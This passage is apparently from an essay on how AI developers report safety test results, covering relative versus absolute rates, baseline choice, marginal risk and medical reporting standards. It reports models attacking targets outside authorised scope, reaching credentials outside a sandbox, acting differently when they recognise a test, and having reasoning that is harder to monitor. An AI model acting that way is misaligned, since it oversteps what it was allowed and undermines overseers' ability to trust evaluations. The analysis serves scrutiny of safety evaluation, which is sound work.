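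"Significantly" here describes relative reductions of 63% to 82%, but a reader could also take it to mean statistically significant. The overview features the 53% reduction in flags, which is the smallest reduction in the table, so the figure doesn't seem to have been chosen to flatter the results. It is also the only one that comes from real past tasks, which is a good reason to feature it.

The overview claims that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but leaves out that Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of samples in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenges. Both can be true, because the institute's result has no comparison with Sol.

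Even the card's account of that test is incomplete. It reports that Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission and sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages, but it doesn't give the denominator for the 27%. If going ahead means attacking a target, the denominator can't be all 499 samples, because Astra attacked in only 12% of them.

OpenAI did include one important piece of bad news in the overview, that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. The card contains a nearly identical copy of the overview, with an added sentence that directs readers to the limitations of the alignment tests. People who read only the separate overview page miss this warning. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of those limitations.

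### How Anthropic describes its results

In the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic calls the model's performance on its standard safety tests "broadly comparable" to that of Opus 5. The harmless response rate on single requests fell slightly, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the model did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic deserves credit for listing the regressions, but the summary gives no rates, so a reader can't tell whether the improvement on biological weapons outweighs them.

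A harmless response rate counts successes, so "slightly lower" could describe a fall from 99.6% to 99.2%, which would double the rate of harmful responses from 0.4% to 0.8%.

"Within the margin of error", Anthropic's description of the small drop in election integrity, also needs care. It means that the data are compatible with no change, which is weaker than evidence that nothing changed. The phrase could also refer either to the margin around each model's score or to the margin around the difference between them. Suppose one model fails on 2.0% of prompts, give or take 0.5 points, and another on 2.8%, give or take 0.6. Their intervals overlap, from 1.5% to 2.5% and from 2.2% to 3.4%. If the samples are independent, the margin for the difference is:

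√(0.5² + 0.6²) = 0.78 points

The interval for the 0.8-point difference therefore runs from 0.02 to 1.58 points and just excludes zero. A writer who checked only whether the two intervals overlapped would wrongly conclude that the difference could easily be due to chance.

For agents, Anthropic sometimes gives only a ranking. Of the models it evaluated, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks at the highest rate and refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. The ranking doesn't show how large the gaps were. If all the models refused between 97% and 98% of malicious requests, the difference would hardly matter. If the others refused 97% and Opus 5.5 refused 70%, it would be ten times as likely to help with a malicious request. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, so the rates and the gaps between models might differ for customers.

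Anthropic has reported prompt injection more fully. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, gives the rates for both one attempt and 15. OpenAI's chart of the Gray Swan results for Astra also shows the rates for one, 10 and 15 attempts, but the text beside it quotes only those for 15. Anyone who copies that text into a news story or a procurement document therefore passes on only the rates for a persistent attacker.

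### The choice of comparator

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. According to Pogorelec, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The size of the improvement depends almost entirely on which older model is the baseline.

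| Measure | Mythos 5.2 v. Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.2 v. Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction | 6% | 92% |
| Difference in points | 0.2 | 35.9 |
| Odds ratio | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Number needed to harm | 500 | 2.8 |

A test with about 20 scenarios per model would usually detect the difference from Mythos 5. Detecting a true difference as small as the one from Opus 5.5 would take about 120,000 scenarios per model. The headline of Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, is therefore well supported for a comparison with Mythos 5 but not with Opus 5.5. The most relevant baseline for a customer deciding whether to upgrade is the immediate predecessor, Mythos 5.1, which neither comparison uses.

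Mythos 5 seemed a reasonable baseline at launch. Anthropic's launch post described its overall level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. That assessment covered many kinds of behaviour, including deception and cooperation with misuse, so it is consistent with a rate of 39% in one test designed to tempt the model. Together, the two results show that a general comparison with a similar model can miss a specific weakness.

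The reported rate also depends on how failure is defined. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes what appears to be the same Anthropic test. It reports that recent Claude models reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but go on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. A reader who takes "escape" to mean any reach outside would therefore greatly underestimate the rate by relying on the 3.1% figure. The paper also reports that simple measures cut such reaching by "up to 96%", which is the best result and not necessarily a typical one. A 96% cut would lower a rate of 25% to 1%.

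Differences in how often the models recognise a test could also reverse the narrower comparison. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to look for cases where a model treated an audit as a test and this affected a choice. It found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The card gives absolute rates for several models, which is more than many safety results include, but cheema objects that it barely estimates how the awareness changed the models' behaviour.

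A rough calculation shows why that matters. Suppose the same shares applied in the sandbox test, and that neither model ever misbehaved when it was aware of being tested. The rates among the remaining scenarios would be:

- Mythos 5.2: 3.1% ÷ 0.57 = 5.4%
- Opus 5.5: 3.3% ÷ 0.64 = 5.2%

Mythos 5.2 would then be slightly worse than Opus 5.5 instead of slightly better. Both assumptions are extreme, and even the adjusted rate of 5.4% is far below 39%, so Mythos 5.2 still seems to be an improvement over Mythos 5.

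OpenAI's comparisons also depend on which older model is the baseline. In its workplace tests with the default policy, Astra caused 63% fewer misaligned outcomes than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a rate of 8.0%. GPT-5.6 Terra, another model in the same family as Sol, had a rate of 5.7%, so the reduction compared with Terra is 47%. Sol is the natural baseline because Astra is its successor, but a company switching from Terra should expect less improvement.

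One document can also use several baselines. In the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic compares the model with Opus 5 on harmlessness, with Fable 5.1 on the robustness of cyber safeguards, and with Mythos 5.1 on biological capabilities. There are plausible reasons for this, such as that customers would be replacing Opus 5 and that Mythos 5.1 has more advanced capabilities. But changing the baseline between claims lets a developer choose a flattering one each time, so readers need either the reason for each choice or results for the same few models throughout.

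As with GPT-5.6 Sol, a comparator's name may not fully identify it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls them "two configurations" of one model, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the newer pair also differ only in their safeguards. A result for Mythos may therefore not apply to Fable, the version available to everyone. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than those it launched. Testing the current version helps a customer who is switching today, but if OpenAI has improved the older model since launch, the new model's advantage will look smaller than it would against the original.

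### Added risk and total risk

Developers must also choose whether to compare a new model with models already in use or with a world that has none. The risk a new model adds to what is already available is called marginal risk. Anthropic focused on marginal risk in the summary of the Opus 5 card. It had judged that Fable 5, which was already on general release, posed very low alignment risk. It argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties.

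This is a reasonable argument for a release decision, because withholding a model prevents little harm if people can get the same help elsewhere. But it depends on the earlier assessment being correct. If Anthropic had underestimated the risk from Fable 5, it would probably underestimate the risk from Opus 5 too, and comparing the two would not expose the error.

Small increases can also compound. If each of seven releases raises a risk by 10% over the one before, every report can accurately call the change modest, but the last model's risk is 1.95 times the original (1.1⁷). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's biological assessments, writing that "the frog continues to boil" and asking what score would have triggered the next level of safeguards. But he agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 did not reach that level.

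Readers can spot this kind of drift more easily when a report states the level of risk alongside the comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. By September, the Opus 5.5 card described the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The two ratings may not cover exactly the same thing, and words are a coarse scale, but statements such as "similar to the previous model" would not show readers even a possible change.

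Marginal risk is especially misleading when several developers offer similar models. Suppose 10 in 1,000 people who attempt a dangerous task succeed without AI, and 30 in 1,000 succeed with any one of five equally capable models. Withdrawing one model would leave the success rate at 30 in 1,000, because people could use the other four. Each developer can therefore accurately say that its own model adds no risk, although the five models together add 20 successes per 1,000 people who attempt the task.

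If four of the developers then introduced effective safeguards, the fifth model would be responsible for all 20, and its marginal risk would rise from zero to the maximum without any change to the model. This is a problem for safety policies that depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for instance, allowed the company to adjust its requirements, subject to several conditions, if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If developers each wait for the others to act, they could all keep weak safeguards while reporting no added risk.

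Comparing a model with a world without AI avoids this, but nobody can observe that world directly. In one of the tests that Mowshowitz quotes from the Mythos 5.2 card, teams used the model on demanding scientific tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The model therefore saved about 15 days compared with unaided work, which is 6.6 days more than its predecessor saved. "Without it" is ambiguous, because the teams might have had no AI at all or a slightly older model.

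These are also graders' estimates, whereas the study of novices in the biology laboratory had a control group. That design costs more but gives the rates both with and without the model. Adding a third group with an older model would measure the total and marginal effects in one trial.

Measuring AI's effect on AI research is harder still, because there is no comparable company working without AI to measure Anthropic against. The Opus 5.5 card states that the company's internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling of its pace of development. Mowshowitz cites a later estimate by the independent evaluator METR that AI speeds up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, just short of doubling, and potentially up to 3. He disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but a single ratio this uncertain can't settle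 the disagreement.

### Reporting rules that AI developers could borrow

Medicine had similar problems and developed rules for reporting. Under CONSORT, the checklist that leading medical journals use for randomised trials, researchers should report the result for each group, the estimated effect and its precision. For yes-or-no outcomes, CONSORT recommends both absolute and relative effects. These rules also suit AI tests, and developers could follow them with almost no extra work because they already have the counts.

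Researchers who follow CONSORT also include a diagram showing how many participants they considered, excluded and analysed. An equivalent for the coding comparison would start with all of OpenAI's past Codex tasks and show how many OpenAI dropped because it couldn't recover the conversation or the workspace. The card describes these exclusions but gives no numbers for them. If the dropped tasks were unusually complex, the remaining 54,218 might be safer than the full set.

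Researchers who follow CONSORT must also identify the main outcome they chose in advance. The same requirement would help with AI safety reports, which can contain dozens of tests. In the Astra comparison, the size of the improvement depended on the severity cutoff. Unless a developer named its main outcome beforehand, readers can't rule out that it chose its headline result after seeing the results.

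The rules on random allocation fit comparisons between models less well, because two models can do the same tasks, while a patient usually can't take both treatments under identical conditions. When both models do the same tasks, developers should instead report how many tasks only one of them failed.

The standard table in GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, gives the risk with and without a treatment, usually per 1,000 people, beside the relative effect. Most AI failures are too rare for that denominator. For example, Sol had 1.3 severity-3 flags per 1,000 tasks and Astra had 0.6. The format works well with a denominator of 10,000 tasks. The intervals here treat the two models' runs as independent.

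| Monitor flags | Sol per 10,000 tasks | Astra per 10,000 tasks | Fewer with Astra (95% interval) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 or 2 | 1,946 | 1,362 | 584 (540 to 628) | 0.70 (0.68 to 0.72) |
| Severity 3 | 13.5 | 6.3 | 7.2 (3.5 to 10.9) | 0.47 (0.31 to 0.70) |
| Severity 4 | 0 | 0 | None observed | Undefined |

A GRADE table also rates the certainty of each result as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as biased measurement, imprecision or "indirectness", meaning that the people studied differ from those the reader cares about. Indirectness is the usual weakness of AI safety tests. The severity-3 result would be less certain for a company outside OpenAI because every task came from OpenAI's staff, and perhaps also because the monitor may catch fewer of Astra's failures than of Sol's. GRADE's practice of starting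 randomised trials at "high" doesn't suit AI tests, because even a well-controlled test can be a poor guide to real use.

Launch posts and overviews resemble advertisements more than trial reports. In its 2023 guidance on drug advertisements to consumers, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that companies give absolute figures next to any relative one, include results for the comparison group, and use whole numbers where possible. An AI developer following this approach would replace "roughly half as many flags" with "about 6 flags per 10,000 tasks, compared with about 13 for the previous model".

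The guidance is not binding, but drug advertisements must be consistent with a label that the regulator has approved. An AI developer writes both the overview and the card it is based on, so better numbers in the overview would help readers understand a result but would not give them an independent check on it.

STREAM, a standard for AI that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, sets out what a model report should include about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The items include how the test relates to a real threat, how the developer graded the answers, how hard it tried to bring out the model's full ability, and how uncertain the result is. Most of these items apply equally to failure rates. The effort to bring out a model's ability corresponds to the number of attempts an attacker gets, and the grading details would let readers judge how many failures the grader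 misses.

STREAM also calls for a baseline, such as the performance of human experts, which is harder to provide for failures. Few companies know, for example, how often their engineers use a password without permission. Human rates are available for some failures, such as car crashes, and give readers a reference point that doesn't change with each model release. For most AI failures, the baseline will have to be another model.

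The medical rules hardly address the need to identify exactly what was compared. A drug keeps the same formula for decades, but a developer can change a model, its system prompt or its safeguards within weeks and keep the name. A safety report therefore has to specify both configurations exactly, including version, reasoning effort and safeguards, or nobody will be able to repeat the comparison after the next update.
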